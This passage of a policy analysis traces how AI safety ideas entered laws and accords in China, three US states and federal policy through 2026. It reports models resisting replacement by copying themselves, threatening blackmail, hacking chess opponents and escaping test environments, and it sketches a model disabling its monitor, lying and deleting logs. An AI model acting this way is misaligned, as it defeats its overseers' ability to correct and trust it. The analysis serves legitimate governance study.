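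The warning also takes up a single sentence in a long essay about diplomacy. It follows passages on deepfakes, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons, and Qing concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. Most of the rest of the essay is about unequal access to AI and unnamed countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. Qing wants AI kept under human control and wants safety red lines that nobody may cross, but recommends cooperating first on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because those subjects are less sensitive.

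All this can be read as diplomacy. Concern about losing control of AI supports China's case for global institutions in which it has a large say, and the essay appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen. According to a Sina Finance report of the planning agency's briefing (2026), Wang likewise moved straight from the year's AI incidents to an appeal for multilateral rules.

Yet diplomacy explains the technical documents less well. Sheehan and Singer point out that officials launched Framework 2.0 during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later, and that the first framework had mainly affected domestic standards. Circuit breakers and risk grades are also more useful to Chinese engineers than to foreign ministers. And the danger no longer comes only from American models. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3,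 a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a British test environment.

A third reading is that the emphasis on "controllable" AI is about state control. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's fear that AI could escape human control "and therefore the party's". That motive is compatible with sincere concern about safety, since a government that wants extensive control has an extra reason to oppose AI that nobody controls. The two motives would lead to different judgments about a model that obeyed the Party perfectly but was dangerous to everyone else, or about a safe model that answered questions about politics.

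China's binding rules so far support the sceptics' view, because China has made real sacrifices to control content but few to prevent loss of control. A legal duty to test models for escape before release, and to withhold those that fail, would slow Chinese developers in their race with American ones and would be hard to explain as diplomacy. Wang's list of priorities for the new law did not include such a duty.

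## From the Asilomar principles to frontier AI laws in three US states

California has gone further than China in writing loss of control into binding law. In 2018 its legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI principles, which AI researchers had helped to write the year before. In September 2025 the state enacted SB 53, the first US state law specifically about frontier models. It requires large developers to publish how they manage the risk that a model evades their control. SB 53 took very little from the Asilomar principles and much more from safety policies that AI companies had written for themselves.

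### Twenty-three principles and a resolution

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, gathered AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers at Asilomar in California. Max Tegmark, one of the institute's founders, had co-written the 2015 survey that separated verification from control. The institute asked participants for their priorities in advance and drafted a list from the answers. The final version included only principles that 90 percent of the scientists agreed on (New Atlas, *Move over Asimov*), a requirement that favours broad wording.

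The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include several of the safety researchers' concerns. Under the principles, AI systems should be safe throughout their lifetime, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible", and the goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values. Systems that improve or copy themselves must be subject to "strict safety and control measures", the firmest wording on the list. The "Human Control" principle is weaker than its title suggests, because it covers people choosing whether to delegate a decision but not taking the decision back.

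Kevin Kiley, a member of the California Assembly, introduced a resolution on the Asilomar principles in April 2018. He told Techwire that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". The resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), reprints all 23 with only a comma changed and supports them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy on AI. The Senate passed it unanimously on 30 August.

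California's endorsement quoted the Asilomar principles verbatim and cited them explicitly, but it had no legal effect. In its announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), the institute acknowledged that the principles do not establish enforceable policies. Signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and researchers at Google, Facebook and OpenAI, so legislators were endorsing a list that people in the industry had already signed.

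A second resolution, in 2023, got less far than the first. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it "virtually identical" to the first and said the principles were as relevant as ever. The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0, but Plural Policy's legislative record, *ACR 96* (2023), shows no progress after it went to a Senate committee. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced a bill that, unlike the resolutions, would impose legal duties.

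### The shutdown rule that failed

Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and $100 million to train. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), has the most direct rule on controllability of the American bills discussed here. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run, the model, and every derivative of it that the developer controlled.

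The rule settled several questions that the OECD's override clause left open, including who had to provide the mechanism and when. The developer had to describe in advance the conditions under which it would use the mechanism and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded and were running themselves, since no developer could switch those off. Like the OECD's clause, the rule did not address whether a model might have a reason to avoid being stopped.

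The bill had more than one source. Inside Global Tech traced some of its concepts to a 2023 White House executive order. ASIS International reported that Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made. The Assembly committee's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems". The letter helped the campaign for the bill, but it can't have been the source because they published it four months after Wiener introduced the bill.

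Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules better grounded in evidence.

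A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it before training starts | No requirement |
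| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; the developer describes how it decides |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

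So the objection about size does not explain why one bill failed and the other passed. If anything, SB 53 is more open to that objection, because its revenue test excludes a small company with a powerful model from the main duties. Business groups made this complaint about SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. The duties changed between the two bills, and their burden on developers seems the better explanation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that critics had attacked the shutdown rule as technically infeasible and as a barrier to open-source development.

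### The governor's experts

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In the report, published in June 2025, the group recommended transparency about risks, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. They wanted to prevent AI companies from concealing their own test results, as tobacco companies had concealed their knowledge that smoking causes cancer.

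The evidence that the report influenced SB 53 is strong. The legislature names it in the law's findings, the introductory statements that explain why legislators acted. The law also repeats some of the report's wording. The experts warned that capable systems might deceive people, "including circumventing oversight mechanisms", and developers must now assess the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". But legislators adopted the experts' advice selectively. The experts had advised against generic thresholds based on a developer's size, but the legislature kept the revenue test. They had also emphasised independent evaluation, but the legislature removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030. Haas's theory explains the experts' influence on the law's framing better than it explains the cuts, which followed objections from opponents.

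Safety research itself appears in an official document that accompanied the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Under "loss of control", the committee's staff retold the story of the boat-racing program that circled a lagoon to collect points, and compared it to the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". They also cited:

- an experiment in which a model that was due for replacement copied its code over to where the new version was to go;
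- a study of models that were losing at chess and tried to hack their opponent;
- Anthropic's test of Claude 4, in which the model learned that an engineer who was about to replace it was having an affair, and indicated that it would blackmail him.

Reward hacking therefore reached a legislature nine years after the White House report, though the staff described it in an anecdote about loss of control and did not use the term. They added that experts disagree considerably about the danger and that the evidence came from research settings. They wrote the analysis for a hearing on 11 September, when the text of the bill was essentially final, so it shows how they explained the bill to legislators but is weaker evidence of where the bill's wording came from.

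### Promises that companies had already made

The second source of SB 53 was the industry's own soft law. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out what safeguards it would need as its models became more capable, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar documents. Typically, a company picks a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, decides what test result would count as a model having it, and lists the protections it will add if a model reaches that result.

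The frameworks that sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 were of this kind. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, but nobody could enforce either promise.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, in which the legislature finds that major developers have "already voluntarily established" the publication of frontier AI frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislature adds that not all of them report consistently or in enough detail, so reporting must become mandatory. The law now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, the use of outside evaluators, and the security of unreleased models.

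Anthropic said it supported SB 53 because the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. Without a law, it argued, companies might cut back their safety programmes to compete. The argument is sound, but Anthropic also stood to gain from a law that bound its rivals and required little new work from Anthropic itself. Other supporters included the Future of Life Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded. Their support is the only documented link between Asilomar and SB 53, which does not mention the principles, and it shows at most that some of the same people were involved in both.

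SB 53 is weaker than the industry's Seoul commitments in one respect, because it does not require developers to hold back a model whose risks are too high. A developer has to describe how it reviews risks when deciding whether to release a model, but one that always decides to release can still comply. A promise to hold back a model becomes enforceable only if the developer puts it in its own framework.

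### What counts as losing control

SB 53 deals with control in its definitions of *catastrophic risk*, which determines what developers must plan for, and *critical safety incident*, which determines what they must report.

A catastrophic risk has to meet a test of scale and a test of conduct. The scale is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The conduct has to be one of three things:

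- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

Under the statute, evasion of control is a catastrophic risk only if it threatens harm on the required scale. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary instead presents the scale of harm and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives, which would make any evasion of control a catastrophic risk.

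The legislature did not define "evading" or "control", whereas the EU's code defines loss of control as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. "Evading" also suggests that the model does something. If a fire destroys the only computer from which a company can shut its model down, the company has lost control in the EU's sense, even though the model has not evaded anyone's control.

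The definition of a critical safety incident covers four events: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", and certain kinds of deception. If a model that runs a hospital's computers stops following staff instructions and one patient is hurt, the developer has to report a loss of control, although the harm is far below the catastrophic scale. If the model instead destroys $900 million worth of equipment and hurts nobody, the developer probably does not have to report it. Legislators narrowed several categories from earlier drafts to cover only events that cause actual harm.

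The European Commission called the escapes of AI agents in 2026 "loss-of-control incidents", and they fit the EU's definition, but the companies may be able to rely on the EU's exemption for testing before release. California's law plainly applies to unreleased models, since it covers their "development, storage, use, or deployment" and requires developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. But the escapes would probably not count as a reportable loss of control in California, because the law's definition requires an injury and breaking into another organisation's computers injures nobody directly.

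### Deception inside and outside a test

Deception is the only one of the four types of incident that a developer must report even if no harm has occurred. The rule applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

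Suppose a company tests whether its new model would disable the software that monitors it. In a simulated office, testers tell the model that the monitoring is about to block its work and give it a way to turn the monitoring off. The model does so and, when a tester asks, denies it. The result is alarming, but the company doesn't have to report it because the test was designed to provoke that behaviour. A month later, while writing ordinary software for the company's engineers, the same model runs a job without permission and deletes the log entries to hide it from the monitoring team. This time nobody was testing the model for deception, so the company must report the episode within 15 days if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

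The exclusion makes sense because, without it, the companies that tested most thoroughly would have the most incidents to report, and a company could keep its record clean by not testing. But it also means that companies don't have to report the most informative early evidence as incidents. Anthropic's blackmail test would fall under the exclusion. The public may still learn of such a finding, because a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a model.

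The hard cases will be those where a model deceives testers during an evaluation designed to measure something else. For example, a model might lie about what it did while a company is testing how well it finds security flaws. On its plain wording, the exclusion does not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit lying. But a company that would rather not report could describe its tests broadly enough to include eliciting deception among their aims.

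### New York copies, Illinois restores

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. That version banned deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed with legislators to amend it, and in March 2026 she signed a replacement that closely follows California's law.

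The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) clearly copies language from California. Its findings list "wildfire forecasting and prevention", a more obvious concern in California, among the benefits of AI. Wiener had used the same phrase in SB 1047. New York also copied the finding about voluntary frameworks almost word for word. It dropped "loss of control" from the finding on catastrophic risk but kept it in the definition of a critical safety incident.

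Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled substantially on the other two states' laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
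| "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | A form of catastrophic risk | Identical | Identical |
| Loss of control causing death or injury | A reportable incident | Identical | Identical |
| Deception, except in a test designed to elicit it | A reportable incident | Identical | Identical |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
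| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

The laws differ mostly in how much power they delegate to agencies. California's Office of Emergency Services collects the reports, but only the legislature can change the law's main definitions. New York set up an office in its Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules. Large developers must give that office a statement naming their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state.

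Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer, and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. Auditors must assess the company's internal controls, "including its designation and empowerment of senior personnel". The audit section of SB 1047 contained the same phrase. So a provision that failed in California in 2024, and that legislators there cut again in 2025, became law in Illinois, either directly from SB 1047 or through an early draft of SB 53. None of the three states has revived SB 1047's shutdown rule.

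The bill also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which is verification in the policy sense. The auditor's check also fits the engineers' sense, because the law and the developer's own framework serve as the specification. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough to prevent a catastrophe, which is a question of validation.

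### Disclosure or safety?

The most serious criticism of the three laws is that they require developers to write about safety but not to be safe. The California committee's staff wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* similarly says that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about having them show publicly that they have considered the risks.

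Defenders of disclosure reply that it makes a developer's promises enforceable in court. In California and New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty, even if the framework goes well beyond what the legislature would have required. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

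This reply works only for specific promises. Suppose one company's framework commits it to withhold any model that completes at least 10 of 20 escape tasks, and another's commits it to "consider appropriate measures" if a model shows signs of autonomy. If both companies release models that complete 12 tasks, only the first breaks the law. The law therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer. New York slightly counters this by requiring developers to describe their approach "in detail".

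A company can also change its promise, and the state cannot refuse the change. The company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its scaling policy's commitment not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, as Time reported. SB 53 would allow a company to make the same change to any framework published under the law.

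The penalties give companies little reason to worry. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The EU's rules allow fines of up to 3 percent. Business groups called the $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted 60 days to correct mistakes. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine.

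### The first year, and the federal challenge

Only California's law applied during 2026, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how well it is working because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of incidents every year, but only from 1 January 2027.

An early public dispute shows that enforcement would involve interpreting commitments that companies wrote themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour and that the company had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI answered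 that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but was confident that it had complied.

The larger threat to these laws comes from the federal government. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify them and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, so blocking these laws requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

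The administration's main argument is that companies cannot cope with fifty different sets of rules. That is a reasonable worry about state AI laws in general, but it applies less to these three, which share their definitions and most of their duties. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed its law seven months after it. Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market and described the result as a state-led national standard.

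All three state laws also let officials designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, so that a developer that follows the federal rule complies with both. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the companies' frameworks would become voluntary again in the United States.

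## US federal policy since 2023

Voluntary promises have already replaced federal safety requirements for AI developers once. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the safety tests of their most powerful models, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order. In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, six companies promised Trump that they would monitor their models' alignment and hire outside auditors. No statute makes those promises binding, but the Justice Department has begun to refer to them.

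### From promises to an order

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments whose list of risks the G7 and the EU later adapted. They promised to *red-team* any model more powerful than those already available before releasing it, meaning that people inside and outside the company would attack it to find its weaknesses. Testers would check, among other things, whether the model could copy itself or help people make weapons. The companies also promised to publish their models' limitations, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, and study bias. They did not promise to withhold a model that failed a test, and the text did not mention alignment.

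The companies probably needed little persuading to accept outside tests. Reich (2025) argues in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that the tests let them say they were not "grading [their] own homework" and gave them some protection against liability if a disaster happened. Reich, a political philosopher, worked at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 but took no part in the negotiations.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) says that Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on promises that 15 companies had made by then. The wording supports this, since the companies had agreed to test whether models could "self-replicate", and the order asked for test results on "self-replication or propagation".

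*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) was binding. Biden based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Anyone training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to report the training, the measures protecting the model's weights, and the results of red-teaming, but no official gained the power to stop a release. The order defined dangerous models to include those that permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

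Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it. On 23 January, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which set no goals for testing or control.

The voluntary commitments outlasted the binding executive order. In March 2025, Reich knew of no company that had withdrawn from them. The companies had their own reasons to keep their commitments, whereas a president can cancel a predecessor's order alone. Repealing a statute would have required an act of Congress.

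### What remained in 2025

The AI Safety Institute also survived, although Congress never authorised it by statute or funded it. Vice-President Kamala Harris had announced it around the time of the Bletchley summit, to run the tests that companies had agreed to. Its funding came from what Reich calls "couch change" in the Commerce Department's budget. Stanford lent Reich to the government at no cost.

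In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Chesterman notes that Britain and the United States had both renamed their institutes within two years of the Bletchley summit. The American name dropped "safety", but the work changed less. The centre kept its voluntary agreements with companies, and the department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Reich had expected this continuity because a Republican administration had as much reason as a Democratic one to worry about biological weapons and cyberattacks. The department's examples did not include autonomous replication, which Reich lists among the original subjects for testing.

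The administration's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, is mostly about building AI faster and selling more of it, but one section calls for investment in "interpretability, control, and robustness". *Interpretability* is research into how a model arrives at its outputs. The plan recommended a programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, together with the renamed centre and the National Science Foundation. Its stated reason was that a military can't safely rely on a system whose behaviour it can't predict. The plan also kept government evaluations of frontier models for national security risks.

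The plan returned the safety researchers' vocabulary to a research agenda, where it had been in the White House reports of 2016. It could not appropriate money and did not require developers to make their models controllable. One of the orders published with the plan did have practical force, because it allows agencies to buy only language models that prioritise "accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality", as summarised in Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The government was prepared to use its contracts to influence what models say about politics, but not to require that people be able to stop them.

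Both parties supported some of the technical agenda. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) noted that an earlier congressional report, associated with the Democrat Ted Lieu among others, had also recommended better AI evaluations. That may be why evaluations remained in federal policy after the change of government, even though the word "safety" was dropped.

### The accord of September 2026

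Chesterman saw signs in mid-2026 that worries about cybersecurity were changing the politics of AI, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed an order on AI innovation and security. It aimed to reduce burdensome regulation and to "harden" government and private computer systems against attack, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026).

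In early August the White House went over a testing framework under that order with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, a commentator's blog post (Goryachev, 2026), companies could submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. This made pre-release government testing, which the Biden administration had negotiated in 2023, White House policy again, but without the duty to report results.

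The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI had not joined the commitments of 2023. Amazon and Microsoft, which had, are not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

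1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
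4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The year's security incidents are the best explanation for the accord. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems during tests, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. All three companies signed the accord. Its clause on unintended hacking closely matches these incidents and has no counterpart in the 2023 commitments, which were about people misusing models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. Neither Basu's account nor this one includes testimony from anyone who drafted the accord, so the evidence is the timing and the unusually specific similarity between the clause and the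 incidents.

The form of the accord seems to come from finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, strengthened requirements for internal controls, outside auditors and independent audit committees at American listed companies. The accord applies much the same structure to AI models. This is another example of Acharya's grafting, and it changes the meaning of "control" from the safety researcher's sense, people's power over a system, to the auditor's, a procedure that a company uses to catch its own mistakes. None of the accord's four layers calls for a shutdown mechanism.

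Alignment was added to the terms between 2023 and 2026, and monitoring now starts during training, when some of the most dangerous behaviour may first appear. Public reporting, the marking of AI-generated content and research on bias were in the 2023 terms but are not among the four layers. Outsiders were to attack the model under the 2023 terms, but in 2026 they assess the company's controls, which does not necessarily involve attacking the model.

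| Text | Control | Testing | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' commitments, July 2023 | Test whether a model can copy itself | Red-teaming before release, by insiders and outsiders | No |
| Executive order, October 2023 | "Evasion of human control or oversight" is one sign of a dangerous model | Report red-teaming results to the government | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Order on removing barriers, January 2025 | Absent | Absent | No |
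| Action Plan, July 2025 | A subject for research, with interpretability and robustness | Government evaluations for national security | No |
| Accord, September 2026 | Monitor alignment; prevent unintended hacking | Internal team and external auditor assess the controls | No |

The meaning of "super intelligence" has also changed. Researchers use the term for AI far beyond human ability, but the accord uses it for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The government thus adopted the researchers' term without their concerns about superintelligence, in which it had shown little interest.

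Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Basu reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, with companies "accepting responsibility".

The accord originally had no dates, but the companies have since agreed on some with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to convene the board committee.

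These dates make the promises more precise and easier to check. But a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit against, and the audit has no deadline. It is also unclear who may call themselves an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells such accredited assessments, so she has an interest in strict rules, but the question is fair. In finance, a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies, but the accord has no equivalent.

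### How prosecutors can give a promise weight

On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors on judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's procedures for preventing and detecting lawbreaking by its own people. Dille (2026) reports in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the department had created an AI task force a month earlier, partly to serve as its main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

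*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department's nine-page memo cites the accord on the need for rigorous internal controls. Under the guidance, companies should be ready to explain what their AI is authorised to do, how they track its risks, and how managers learn of incidents. Stephen Weiss, a co-chair of the department's task force, wants them to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". These practices roughly correspond to controllability, human oversight and verification in the policy sense. But the department says it will not act as a "general regulator" of AI and that the guidance "creates no new legal obligations".

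Both can be true because prosecutors have discretion. Suppose a middle manager at a software company discovers that its coding agent breaks into other firms' servers to finish jobs faster, and he keeps using it. He may have committed a computer crime, and under US law a company can be criminally liable for what an employee does for its benefit. The accord could then matter at two points.

First, prosecutors decide whether to charge the company as well as the manager. If an internal team noticed the break-ins within a week, stopped the agent and reported them, the company has a good argument for leniency. Smalley quotes the memo as allowing credit for a serious programme "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". If the company had only told the agent to obey the law, its argument is weak, because the memo warns that such instructions do not prove a programme effective.

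The accord could also affect a convicted company's sentence. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, which are advisory, a company starts with a culpability score of 5, and an effective compliance programme reduces it by 3 points. With a base fine of $10 million and no other adjustments, this lowers the recommended fine from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. Under the official commentary, failure to follow "applicable industry practice" counts against a company, even where no regulation requires the practice. The accord is useful evidence of what that practice is, especially if all six companies do what they promised.

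### Reasonable care in the civil courts

Civil courts can use a voluntary text in a similar way. A person is negligent if their failure to take reasonable care harms someone, and no statute has to define reasonable care. In most American courts, departing from an industry's custom is evidence of negligence and following it is evidence of care, but neither is conclusive.

In the classic case, two tugs without working radio receivers missed storm warnings and lost their barges in a gale off the American east coast in 1928. No statute required receivers, and most tug owners had not adopted them. A federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable in 1932 because receivers were cheap and reliable. Judge Learned Hand observed that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting available safeguards. By the same reasoning, a hospital harmed by a runaway AI agent could cite the accord if the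 developer had no outside auditor, though hiring one would not by itself protect the developer from liability.

A promise can also help the company that makes it, which was part of the appeal in 2023. Reich worried that the public would treat the institute's narrow tests as a certificate of safety, and the institute's staff were careful to deny that they were certifying anything. A developer in court could present its external audit the same way.

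### Where the effect stops

A company's compliance programme matters to prosecutors only if there is a crime, and ignoring the accord breaks no law. Under the memo, unplanned behaviour by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability. Prosecutors would have to show something like wilful participation or wilful blindness. The escapes of 2026, as the companies describe them, would be hard to prosecute on that basis, since federal computer crime law mainly covers intentional break-ins. A company that never looks for break-ins may even fare better under the guidance because it has less to explain, provided that it wasn't deliberately avoiding the answer.

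Many states restrict negligence suits over purely financial losses, which are the usual damage when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers. Courts also need a settled practice to compare a developer's conduct with, but Reich complains that in red-teaming every company "makes up a bunch of stuff". Until auditors agree on what to check, almost any audit could count as customary.

The accord is weaker than the EU's code of practice because it is not based on an existing legal duty, whereas the EU code spells out one that Article 55 already imposes. California could enforce the accord's promises if a developer included them in its published framework, but the accord does not call for that.

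Prosecutors can also use their discretion unevenly. Andrew Weissmann, a former head of the department's fraud section, accused the department of plainly failing to apply the guidance to Nvidia, one of the accord's signatories. He wrote that Attorney General Todd Blanche had seen no reason to doubt that Nvidia was a good corporate citizen, although there was no known investigation and the company had never had a chief compliance officer. Weissmann offers no evidence of why the department acted as it did. Still, nobody outside the department can generally force prosecutors to follow such guidance, and a later attorney general could withdraw it as easily as Trump withdrew Biden's order.

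An industry custom is harder to withdraw than the accord or the memo. If outside audits become normal among frontier developers, a court could still treat them as evidence of reasonable care after both documents are no longer in effect.

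## What the cases share, where they differ, and what explains it

Only two of the eight cases have produced duties that already bind developers. The evidence column in the table grades the influence of safety research on each government text, but not the influence of one government on another.

| Case | Research idea | Wording adopted | Change in meaning | Evidence of research influence | Legal status, December 2026 |
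|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House reports, 2016 | Reward hacking | A robot that "won't game its reward function" | Officials explained it as a lack of common sense | Verbatim reuse | Research agendas only |
| Japan's guidelines | Controllability, verification | "Pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" | Control became an ordinary off switch; verifiability became record-keeping | Similarity and timing | Voluntary |
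| OECD principles | Loss of control | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission a system | A stop device, with nothing on the system's incentives | Shared personnel | Political commitment |
| EU high-risk rules | Human control, robustness, security | "Human oversight"; "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" | Verification became conformity assessment | Reuse of technical terms in Article 15; similarity in Article 14 | Binding, but applies only from December 2027 |
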